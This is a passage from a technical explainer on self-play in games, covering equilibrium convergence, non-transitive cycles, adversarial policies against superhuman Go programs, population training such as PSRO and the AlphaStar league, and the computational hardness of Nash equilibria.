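Two newer results, which come closer to practice, concern policy-gradient methods. These methods raise the probability of moves that led to better results. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that such a method can approach the equilibrium of a regularised game with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that at least one strategy produced during training is close to that equilibrium, but not necessarily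 the last one. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* also cites a proof that regularised policy gradients reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. That bound has little practical value in Stratego, where the pieces alone have more than 10³³ possible configurations.

The link between regret and the exploitability of average strategies still holds for neural networks, because it doesn't depend on how a program stores its strategies. But the regret bounds for multiplicative weights and CFR don't show that a neural network's regret is low.

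### Do ordinary policy gradients suffice?

Researchers long assumed that ordinary policy gradients would fail in games with hidden information, and built more complicated methods around fictitious play, CFR or pools of opponents. Rudolph and colleagues tested that assumption in five games, including a version of liar's dice and four versions of noughts and crosses or Hex with hidden moves. These games have millions of decision points but are small enough for a program to compute exploitability exactly. The experiment had two stages:

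1. For each of seven algorithms in each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each.
2. They reran the best five settings with ten new seeds.

The comparison covered 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Magnetic mirror descent and two general-purpose policy-gradient algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and PPG (phasic policy gradient), did best, with roughly equal results. R-NaD and the methods based on fictitious play, CFR and opponent pools sometimes matched them but never did better. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier tests of PPO used too little entropy regularisation, which rewards a player for keeping its choice of moves random and works much like a pull towards the uniform strategy.

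This is good evidence that well-tuned regularisation can replace more elaborate methods, but it isn't conclusive. Four of the five games are similar, and the experiment included only one algorithm from each rival family. Rudolph and colleagues also did the tuning for the rival algorithms after predicting that those algorithms would lose, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving beyond 10 million steps.

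The same approach has since worked in much larger games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. An earlier program, DeepNash, had not reached the level of the best humans despite using about 500 times as much computation in training.

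Ataraxos starts with strong regularisation and large updates, and reduces both during training. Sokota and colleagues say that matching the strength of the regularisation to the size of the updates damps the cycling, as it does in the xy game. The program stayed weak when they reduced the regularisation too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

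Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler method for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. They used PPO with an entropy bonus to train an agent that played only against its current self. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test on the public server, and beat one of the two strongest human players 189 to 67. They tried three pairs of schedules for reducing the entropy bonus and the learning rate, and all three gave similar results, which suggests that the exact shape of the schedule may matter less than Sokota and colleagues believed.

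Straka and colleagues also kept a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. From the 4,000th update onwards, this averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points, or a score of about 59%. The lead had fallen to 32 points by the 39,000th update. The averaged network isn't the average strategy in the convergence theorem. Straka and colleagues leave open why it helps, but suggest that it smooths out abrupt changes and retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

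*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) uses a running average of the agent's weights as the reference strategy during training. A uniform reference pulls the agent towards every legal move, including hopeless ones, while the running average improves along with the agent. In most of the games tested, the running average produced less exploitable strategies than a uniform reference did.

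For Stratego and Generals.io, the evidence comes from matches instead of exact exploitability figures. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him, so his match was a harder test than a single game. But an opponent trained to beat Ataraxos could still find a weakness that he missed.

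## Why can each new version beat the last and still get no stronger?

The self-play loop makes no overall progress in rock-paper-scissors because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In such a game, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, so it may keep beating its predecessors without getting any stronger.

### The disc game

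Rock-paper-scissors has only three pure strategies, so its cycle may look like a quirk of a tiny game. Balduzzi and colleagues show the same behaviour among infinitely many agents in what they call the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates measured from the centre. When agent v = (v₁, v₂) meets agent w = (w₁, w₂), v's payoff is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁,

and w's payoff is the negative of this. The formula equals |v| × |w| × sin θ, where |v| and |w| are the agents' distances from the centre and θ is the anticlockwise angle from v to w. Each agent therefore beats the agents up to half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. Three points spaced evenly around a circle play rock-paper-scissors.

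The best response to an agent w lies on the edge of the disc, a quarter turn clockwise from w. If each new version is a full best response to the last, the agent moves a quarter turn each round and returns to where it started after four. If it takes small steps, it circles clockwise and drifts outwards. Either way, each version beats the last. But every agent's average payoff against the whole disc is zero, so no version is stronger on average than any other. The agent at the centre draws with everyone and is the only one that never loses.

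### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Most games combine real differences in skill with some cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Each agent has a rating f, which is its average payoff against all the agents. When v plays w, the transitive part of v's payoff is f(v) − f(w). The cyclic part is the rest, and it averages zero for each agent across all the agents.

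Suppose A wins 4 points from B, B wins 4 from C, and C wins 1 from A. If we count a draw for each agent against itself, A's rating is (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. The payoffs then split as follows:

| Match | Winner's payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B beats C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C beats A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 3. If self-play starts from C, it can move to B, then to A, then back to C. The rating rises twice and then falls by 2, even though each new version beats the last.

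These ratings depend on which agents the average includes, so adding new opponents can change all of them. Elo ratings, the standard in chess and Go, predict the result of a match from the difference between the players' ratings. They can't represent a cycle, because the higher-rated player is always the favourite.

### Are cycles rare among strong players?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling at that skill level. Many competing styles exist at middling skill, but few strategies are nearly unbeatable and few lose to almost everything.

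They tested this on nine games. Eight were small board games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each of these they created about 1,000 agents that searched ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose. The data for the ninth game came from 900 agents produced while training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Czarnecki and colleagues put the results of all the match-ups in a payoff table and grouped the agents:

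1. They computed an equilibrium of the table and put the agents it used into the first cluster.
2. They removed those agents and repeated the procedure on the rest until none remained.

A large cluster contains many agents of similar skill that counter one another. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller towards the weakest and strongest play. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 records of xiangqi (Chinese chess) games from an online platform. It also found a cycle among checkpoints saved while training AlphaZero, a self-play method, on xiangqi.

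Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. At each step, they replaced the oldest agent with the weakest one that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled in all nine games. Populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment, but no population was large enough in the disc game.

There is only limited evidence that a program that starts out strong, perhaps by imitating human experts, will meet few cycles. Even in 3×3 Go, the strongest clusters contained several agents, so some variety of style still mattered. The AlphaStar agents were a skewed sample, because training had selected later agents to beat earlier ones. In Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, the clusters grow as skill increases.

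A higher cluster as a whole does at least as well as a lower one, but one of its members can lose to a much weaker agent. Czarnecki and colleagues expect this to affect learning algorithms more than people, because training can produce strategies that beat the chosen opponents but are otherwise poor.

### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a hard test for the optimistic reading because it is zero-sum, players can see the whole board, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

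KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, which forms a cycle among players of very different overall strength. The adversary wins by steering KataGo into a kind of position that the program misjudges but that people easily learn to handle. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without retraining, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

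*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table gives the results, with "visits" measuring how much the defending program searches before each move. KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

| Defence | Defender's visits | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on example positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
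| Practice on example positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on example positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence by starting a small fraction of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary then stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that used variations of the attack. They also trained one that exploited an unrelated weakness, and it won 91% of its games after training with 6% as much computation as the defender.

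The second defence alternated between training the defender against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new defender. The final defender beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The last adversary, trained with 26% of the defender's computation, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so extra search protected the defender against this adversary.

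The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained the new program from scratch by self-play, and it had the same weakness. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same habits gives the program little reason to explore unfamiliar positions. This inference by elimination is plausible, but they didn't test a strong Go program trained any other way, and they acknowledge that deep learning in general could be responsible.

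Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders against known ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods that train against many strategies might discover new attacks automatically.

### Training against a population

Population training keeps a collection of opponents instead of only the latest one. Its simplest form with a guarantee is the double oracle method, which H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003. Each player starts with a few strategies. The method computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies, then adds each player's best response to it from the full game. It repeats this until neither player has a response that does better than the equilibrium, so exploitability in the full game is zero.

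In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response is scissors. Once all three moves are available, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture, no response does better, and the method stops. The simple self-play loop finds the same three strategies in the same order but keeps cycling through them, because it never computes how to mix them.

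Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to games too large for exact best responses. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Run many games between each pair of opposing policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
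3. Use the table to compute a mixture of policies for each player, for example an equilibrium.
4. Freeze these mixtures. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies, fill in the missing entries of the table, and return to step 3.

The result is a mixture of policies, so the developer has to keep all of them, as with the average strategy. Freezing the opponents in step 4 restores the fixed environment that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes.

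The rule in step 3 determines the training method. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the simple self-play loop, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle method. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may play badly in situations the mixture never reaches. They therefore give every policy in the population some chance of being the opponent.

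In two-player zero-sum games, PSRO approaches an equilibrium if step 4 keeps finding improvements. If reinforcement learning misses a weakness like KataGo's, PSRO will miss it too.

### Does it work better than self-play?

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) compares PSRO with self-play in a small grid world. An agent searches a platform surrounded by lava for a goal it can't see, and loses a point for each step that doesn't reach the goal. An adversary chooses where to hide the goal and pays a large penalty for hiding it in the lava. At equilibrium the adversary has to vary its hiding place unpredictably.

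Under self-play, the strategies cycled and were nearly deterministic for most of training. The agent's average score for the worst reachable goal never rose above −9. PSRO, which could mix several search routes, approached an equilibrium and did better. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Self-play also had only a very small entropy bonus, and Rudolph and colleagues' results suggest a larger one might have reduced the cycling.

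Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three versions of PSRO in Blotto and the related game differentiable Lotto. After the same number of training steps, the final self-play agent did worst in both games. They then let self-play use all its past versions as a population. Self-play still came last in Lotto, but in Blotto it slightly beat two of the three PSRO versions. Some of the benefit of population training may therefore come from keeping old agents, regardless of how the method chooses opponents.

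PSRO requires a lot of computation for two reasons. First, each round trains new policies that may have to relearn basic skills, and in the worst case the method must find every strategy in the game. Second, the payoff table grows quickly. With two players and 100 policies each, it has 10,000 entries, each estimated from simulated games. With n players and K policies each, it has Kⁿ entries. Researchers were still trying to reduce this computation in 2026. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) concerns the training of new policies, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) concerns the simulated games.

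### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind (2019) announced AlphaStar as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained it in a league of 12 learning agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against themselves and all past players. They met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
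- Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters trained against all past players, to find weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The agents periodically added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. All the agents started by imitating human games, and the exploiters returned to that starting point from time to time to find new strategies. Training the 12 agents took 44 days on 384 of Google's specialised AI chips, 32 for each agent.

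In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared different ways of choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached an Elo rating of 1519, close to the 1540 of an even mixture of self-play and games against past players, but the self-play agent forgot more. It won an average of only 46% of games against whichever past version did best against it at each point in training, compared with about 70% for the other methods. Training only against past players also reduced forgetting, but the agents' Elo ratings were below 1300. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the mixture raised its rating from 1540 to 1824.

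The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. But the matches were anonymous, so opponents couldn't study it over repeated games, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches did not directly measure how exploitable it was. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later trained exploiters with specific goals, and these found weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's exploiters did. So a league can look more robust than it is if its exploiters are weak.

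### Finding cycles with a cross-play table

A developer can look for cycles in a training run by saving checkpoints and playing each one against all the others. If training has made steady progress, each checkpoint beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors self-play, each version beats the one just before it, so comparing only neighbours would miss the cycle. Playing every pair exposes it, because the results repeat every three versions and, in the long run, the older version wins half of the decisive matches between non-neighbours.

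A longer cycle can be much harder to spot. The table below shows five checkpoints, with the row player's result in each match:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | loss | loss | loss | win |
| **2** | win | – | loss | loss | loss |
| **3** | win | win | – | loss | loss |
| **4** | win | win | win | – | loss |
| **5** | loss | win | win | win | – |

If 100 checkpoints each beat all the earlier ones, except that the last loses to the first, only one of the 4,950 pairings reveals the cycle. A developer who tested ten random checkpoints would have a 1 in 110 chance of including both the first and the last. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of this form with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, although the strategies are artificial and signal their identity, then win or lose on purpose.

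Given results for every pair of agents, Czarnecki and colleagues count cycles of length three by making a matrix with 1 for each win and 0 otherwise, then cubing it. Each diagonal entry is the number of such cycles through one agent. If there are no draws, any longer cycle implies at least one of length three. With draws, the count can miss a longer cycle. In the disc game, for example, best-response self-play cycles through four agents, but opposite agents draw, so the count is zero.

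Even a full table covers only the agents in it. If it includes rock and paper but not scissors, paper looks like simple progress over rock. Tseng and colleagues made a full table for their nine rounds of Go training. With a modest amount of search, the defenders generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries did well against all the earlier defenders. This pattern showed no sign of a cycle, yet the adversary they trained separately beat the final defender in 81% of games.

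## What breaks when one player's gain is not the other's loss?

In a general-sum game, the proof that low regret means low exploitability fails at its last step, where the two players' total payoffs cancel.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the two players' payoffs, and S₁ and S₂ the totals they earn over T rounds. Let best₁(ȳ) be the most the row player could earn per round against the column player's average strategy ȳ, and best₂(x̄) the most the column player could earn against x̄. The first two steps of the proof still hold:

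R1 = T × best₁(ȳ) − S₁,
R2 = T × best₂(x̄) − S₂.

Adding the lines now leaves S₁ + S₂, which would be zero in a zero-sum game. Rearranging gives

exploitability of (x̄, ȳ) = (R1 + R2)/T + [(S₁ + S₂)/T − u₁(x̄, ȳ) − u₂(x̄, ȳ)].

The bracket compares the players' combined earnings per round with what they would earn if each independently drew moves from their own average strategy. The two amounts can differ when the players' moves are correlated, for example if both tend to turn left in the same rounds. Learning often produces such correlations because both players react to the same history, and low regret doesn't keep the bracket small.

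### What low regret still guarantees

Low regret does constrain the joint pattern of play, meaning how often each combination of moves occurred. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed move while the others followed the pattern, which is the same condition as having no regret. So if every player's regret grows more slowly than T, the pattern approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in any game, with any number of players, though it may keep moving within that set.

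A Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' moves are independent, but other coarse correlated equilibria can be very poor. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show that they can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies, each of which does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does.

In their example, each player chooses A or B and earns 1 if the choices match. Each choice also has a wasteful version, A− or B−, which counts as the same choice but costs its user 0.4, so nobody should use it. But suppose both players choose A− in half the rounds and both choose B− in the other half. Each earns 0.6 per round. A player who always chose A instead would avoid the cost but match only half the time, earning 0.5. Neither player has any regret, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The same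 holds for any cost up to 0.5.

The pattern depends on the players coordinating. If each draws A− or B− independently with equal probability, they match half the time and earn 0.1 each. Either could earn 0.5 by always choosing A, so the exploitability of the average strategies is 0.8. A developer who wants to use one trained player faces this problem, because extracting that player's strategy from the joint pattern removes the correlation. MacQueen and Wright point out that the result may not be an equilibrium even if all the players use strategies extracted from the same pattern.

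Common learning rules would not end up playing A− and B−. A earns 0.4 more than A− in every round, so under multiplicative weights the weight of A− relative to A shrinks by the same factor each time. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that strictly dominated strategies also disappear under a family of rules that includes regret matching, the rule CFR uses at each decision point. Low regret alone doesn't rule these strategies out, so a proof that they disappear has to use some other property of the learning rule.

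### Shapley's game

In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave the classic example of a game in which the averages never settle. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The row player scores a point by matching the column player, and the column player scores a point by being one step ahead, with 1 following 3. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
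|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each number with probability 1/3. Each then earns 1/3 per round on average, or 2/3 between them, because neither player earns anything in three of the nine cells.

Suppose both players use fictitious play, start with 1, and keep their current move when two moves look equally good. The row player copies the column player's most frequent move so far, and the column player stays one step ahead of the row player's. After the first round, the column player moves to 2. The row player follows once the column player has chosen 2 more often than 1. The column player then moves to 3 once the row player has chosen 2 more often than 1, and so on. Play passes through six cells in a fixed order:

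| Row, column | Who scores | Rounds on first lap | Rounds on second lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Row | 1 | 29 |
| 1, 2 | Column | 2 | 44 |
| 2, 2 | Row | 4 | 66 |
| 2, 3 | Column | 7 | 98 |
| 3, 3 | Row | 12 | 145 |
| 3, 1 | Column | 19 | 214 |

Each stretch lasts longer than the one before because a player has to outweigh a longer history before the opponent responds. In the long run, each stretch is about 1.47 times as long as the previous one and each lap is about ten times as long as the previous lap, so the latest lap always dominates the averages. The row player's most frequent choice is 1 after 118 rounds (64% of rounds), 2 after 282 rounds (62%), and 3 after 641 rounds (61%).

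Over those 641 rounds, the row player scored 257 points and could have scored 263 by always choosing 1. The column player scored 384 and could have scored 390, also by always choosing 1. Each player's regret is 6 points, or less than 0.01 per round, but the exploitability of their average strategies is 0.29. In the first formula in this section, regret accounts for 0.02 of this and the bracketed term for the other 0.27. The bracketed term is the difference between the 1 point per round the players earned together and the 0.73 they would have earned by drawing independently from their average strategies. At the ends of later stretches, the exploitability approaches 0.28 instead of zero.

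In zero-sum games, the players' current strategies may cycle while their averages converge, but in Shapley's game the averages cycle too. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that this can also happen under learning rules other than fictitious play. Under their family of low-regret rules, the averages approach either the equilibrium or the same six-sided loop. In continuous-time fictitious play, nearly all starting points lead to the loop.

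The players do better on the loop than at equilibrium. Each of the loop's six cells gives one player a point, so their combined payoff is 1 per round instead of 2/3. In *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) show that this is not unusual. They consider two-player games whose only equilibrium gives every move some probability. They prove that any such game has a counterpart with the same best responses in which both players earn more from fictitious play than at equilibrium, unless play starts there. To build the counterpart, they rescale each player's payoffs and add bonuses that depend only on the opponent's move. They also found games where players earn more at equilibrium, but these were relatively rare.

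So failing to converge doesn't necessarily hurt the players during training, but it matters to anyone who relies on a property of the equilibrium or wants to stop training and use the resulting strategies.

### Would a better learning rule help?

In zero-sum games, regularisation and optimistic updates make the current strategies settle. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no similar fix can work in all games if each player's rule is uncoupled, meaning that it ignores the other players' payoffs. An uncoupled rule can still respond to what the other players do. Fictitious play, multiplicative weights and ordinary policy gradients are all uncoupled.

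A three-player version of matching pennies illustrates their argument. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. They can't all succeed, so no equilibrium is pure. Suppose player 1 earns *a* for showing heads when player 2 shows tails, and 1 for showing tails when player 2 shows heads. Player 1 is indifferent only if player 2 shows heads with probability *a*/(1 + *a*). Player 2's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 1's payoffs, which player 2's rule does not use.

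1. Change a slightly. Player 2's equilibrium strategy moves, while those of players 1 and 3 stay where they were.
2. Player 2's rule can't detect the change in a, but it must keep player 2 still at every one of these equilibria. So when players 1 and 3 play their equilibrium strategies, player 2 stays still across a whole range of probabilities.
3. It follows that a small change in player 2's own strategy has no direct effect on how fast player 2 moves. The same argument applies to players 1 and 3.
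4. Near an equilibrium, a table of nine numbers describes how each player's speed responds to a small change in each player's strategy. By step 3, the three numbers on its diagonal are zero. Their sum equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues, which determine whether small disturbances grow or shrink. For every disturbance to shrink at a steady rate, all the eigenvalues would need negative real parts, but then their sum couldn't be zero.

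*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) sets out the theorem's conditions. Players adjust their mixed strategies in continuous time, following a smooth rule that depends only on the current strategies and their own payoffs. The equilibrium must also attract nearby play in the strong sense of step 4. A single rule has to work for the whole family of games, so the theorem still allows an uncoupled rule to converge in some of them.

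*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that players who remember the last two rounds and sometimes move at random can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. Each player repeats their move if everyone made the same moves in both rounds and their own move was a best response, and otherwise picks at random. The players are searching at random until they happen to reach an equilibrium. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) notes that one round of memory isn't enough for every game with three moves per player.

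Faster uncoupled methods can't remove the difficulty entirely. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with n players and two moves each, any uncoupled method needs a number of rounds exponential in n to guarantee even a roughly approximate equilibrium. The bound requires no unproved assumption about computation, because it concerns how much the players must learn about one another's payoffs.

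Learning rules that anticipate the opponents' next moves, as optimistic methods do, succeed in some general-sum games and fail in others. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and mixed equilibrium and differ only in whose move affects whom. One anticipatory rule can reach the equilibrium in the first game but not in the second.

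### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

A developer who trains both players knows both payoff functions, so self-play doesn't have to be uncoupled. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a certain two-player game with three moves each, no continuous, deterministic rule without memory leads play to all the Nash equilibria and to nothing else, even if the rule can use all the payoffs.

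The proof depends on the shape of the set of equilibria. In this game, the equilibria form a closed loop inside the space of all strategy pairs, and that space has no holes. A learning rule that carried every starting point to the loop would have to shrink a solid region onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible, so some starting points must lead elsewhere.

Two details narrow this result. First, the game has unusual ties between payoffs, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop into separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues prove that suitable rules exist for all games without such ties. Their example rule picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. Second, the theorem uses a strict definition of convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*,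 explain that even in the game with the loop, a rule can reach some equilibrium from every starting point in the same way.

Settling for approximate equilibria doesn't completely avoid the problem. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues found the same obstacle for approximate equilibria in which each player could gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies. This version of the result still holds under small changes to the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on exact ties.

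Moving straight to an equilibrium is hardly learning, since the equilibrium has to be found before the first step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has a similar flaw. Under their conjecture, if each step were easy to compute, computing equilibria would be easy too, even if the rule needed exponentially many steps. They prove this for the straight-line rule and obtain a related result for a second family of rules, but the general conjecture is open.

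### How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty is finding one. Computer scientists measure this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Its standard problem, End-of-Line, uses a directed graph with up to 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A short program gives the neighbours of any node. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the graph is finite and the path can't revisit a node, which would require an extra arrow into it. But following the path could take about 2ⁿ steps.

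Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. If an algorithm could do it in polynomial time, with the number of steps growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, then End-of-Line and every other problem in PPAD could also be solved in polynomial time. Likewise, a polynomial-time algorithm for End-of-Line would give one for finding equilibria in two-player games. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that high-precision approximation is also hard. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both the number of moves and 1/ε, where ε is the most either player could still gain by changing strategy.

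This result limits self-play. If a learning rule that needs little computation per round always came close to equilibrium after a modest number of rounds, simulating it would quickly solve a problem that researchers believe has no fast algorithm. This limit doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games because linear programming can solve them in polynomial time.

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, but the belief that PPAD is hard does not rest on it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, and the hypothesis stated that solving it takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows like n log log n/√(log n), slightly slower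 than n. PPAD-completeness proofs show that problems can be translated into one another, so they hold however long 3-SAT takes.

Some finer results do assume a similarly named hypothesis, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that End-of-Line takes time 2ⁿ, give or take powers of log n in the exponent. Under this assumption, Rubinstein (2016) proves in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, for two players with n moves each and a fixed, sufficiently small error, finding an approximate equilibrium takes roughly n^(log n) time. This is more than any polynomial and nearly matches the best known algorithm.

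Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, because of that allowance, the new algorithms don't contradict the assumption behind Rubinstein's bound. A larger improvement would contradict it. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99) would also refute the hypothesis for PPAD, because any End-of-Line problem can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size. Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that no such algorithm exists.

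Rough approximations are easier to find when there are few players. Deng and colleagues report that in two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, a polynomial-time algorithm can find strategies from which neither player could gain more than about 0.31 by switching alone. They also prove, under Rubinstein's assumption, that for any limit below 1 on this gain, there is some number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee it. A limit of 1 would guarantee nothing, since no player can gain more than that.

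### Games in which improvement has to stop

The hardness results concern games in general, but some important classes are much better behaved. In a potential game, a single function Φ assigns a number to each combination of moves. Whenever any one player changes moves alone, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

Suppose the players take turns, and each switches only to a move that raises their own payoff.

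1. Every switch raises Φ, so the players never return to an earlier combination of moves.
2. There are finitely many combinations, so the switching must stop.
3. It stops only when nobody can gain by switching alone, which makes the final combination a pure Nash equilibrium.

Any game in which all players receive the same payoff is a potential game, with that payoff as Φ. The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game. Let Φ be 0 if both suspects stay silent, 1 if one accuses and 3 if both accuse. The first suspect to switch to accusing saves one year in prison and the second saves two, which matches the increases in Φ. Suspects who take turns improving their own outcomes therefore always end up accusing each other. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, because players who take turns improving can cycle forever.

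Turn-taking matters in this proof. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and each earns 1 if they step to different sides. If both step left and then best-respond simultaneously, both step right, then left again. Players using low-regret rules can avoid this without taking turns. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that under their family of rules, the average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player potential game. The argument from Φ doesn't show that improvement stops quickly, since the number of strategy combinations can be enormous.

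Fictitious play also converges in two-by-two games. Berger credits the 1961 proof to Koichi Miyazawa. To choose between two moves, a player needs to know only whether the opponent plays the first move more or less often than some threshold. Rescaling a player's payoffs, or adding bonuses that depend only on the opponent's move, leaves that threshold unchanged. If neither player has a move that is always better, these adjustments turn the game into either a zero-sum game or one with identical payoffs, and fictitious play converges in both. Shapley's game shows that convergence can fail when each player has three moves.

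Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* lists further classes of games in which fictitious play converges, including games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out dominated strategies.

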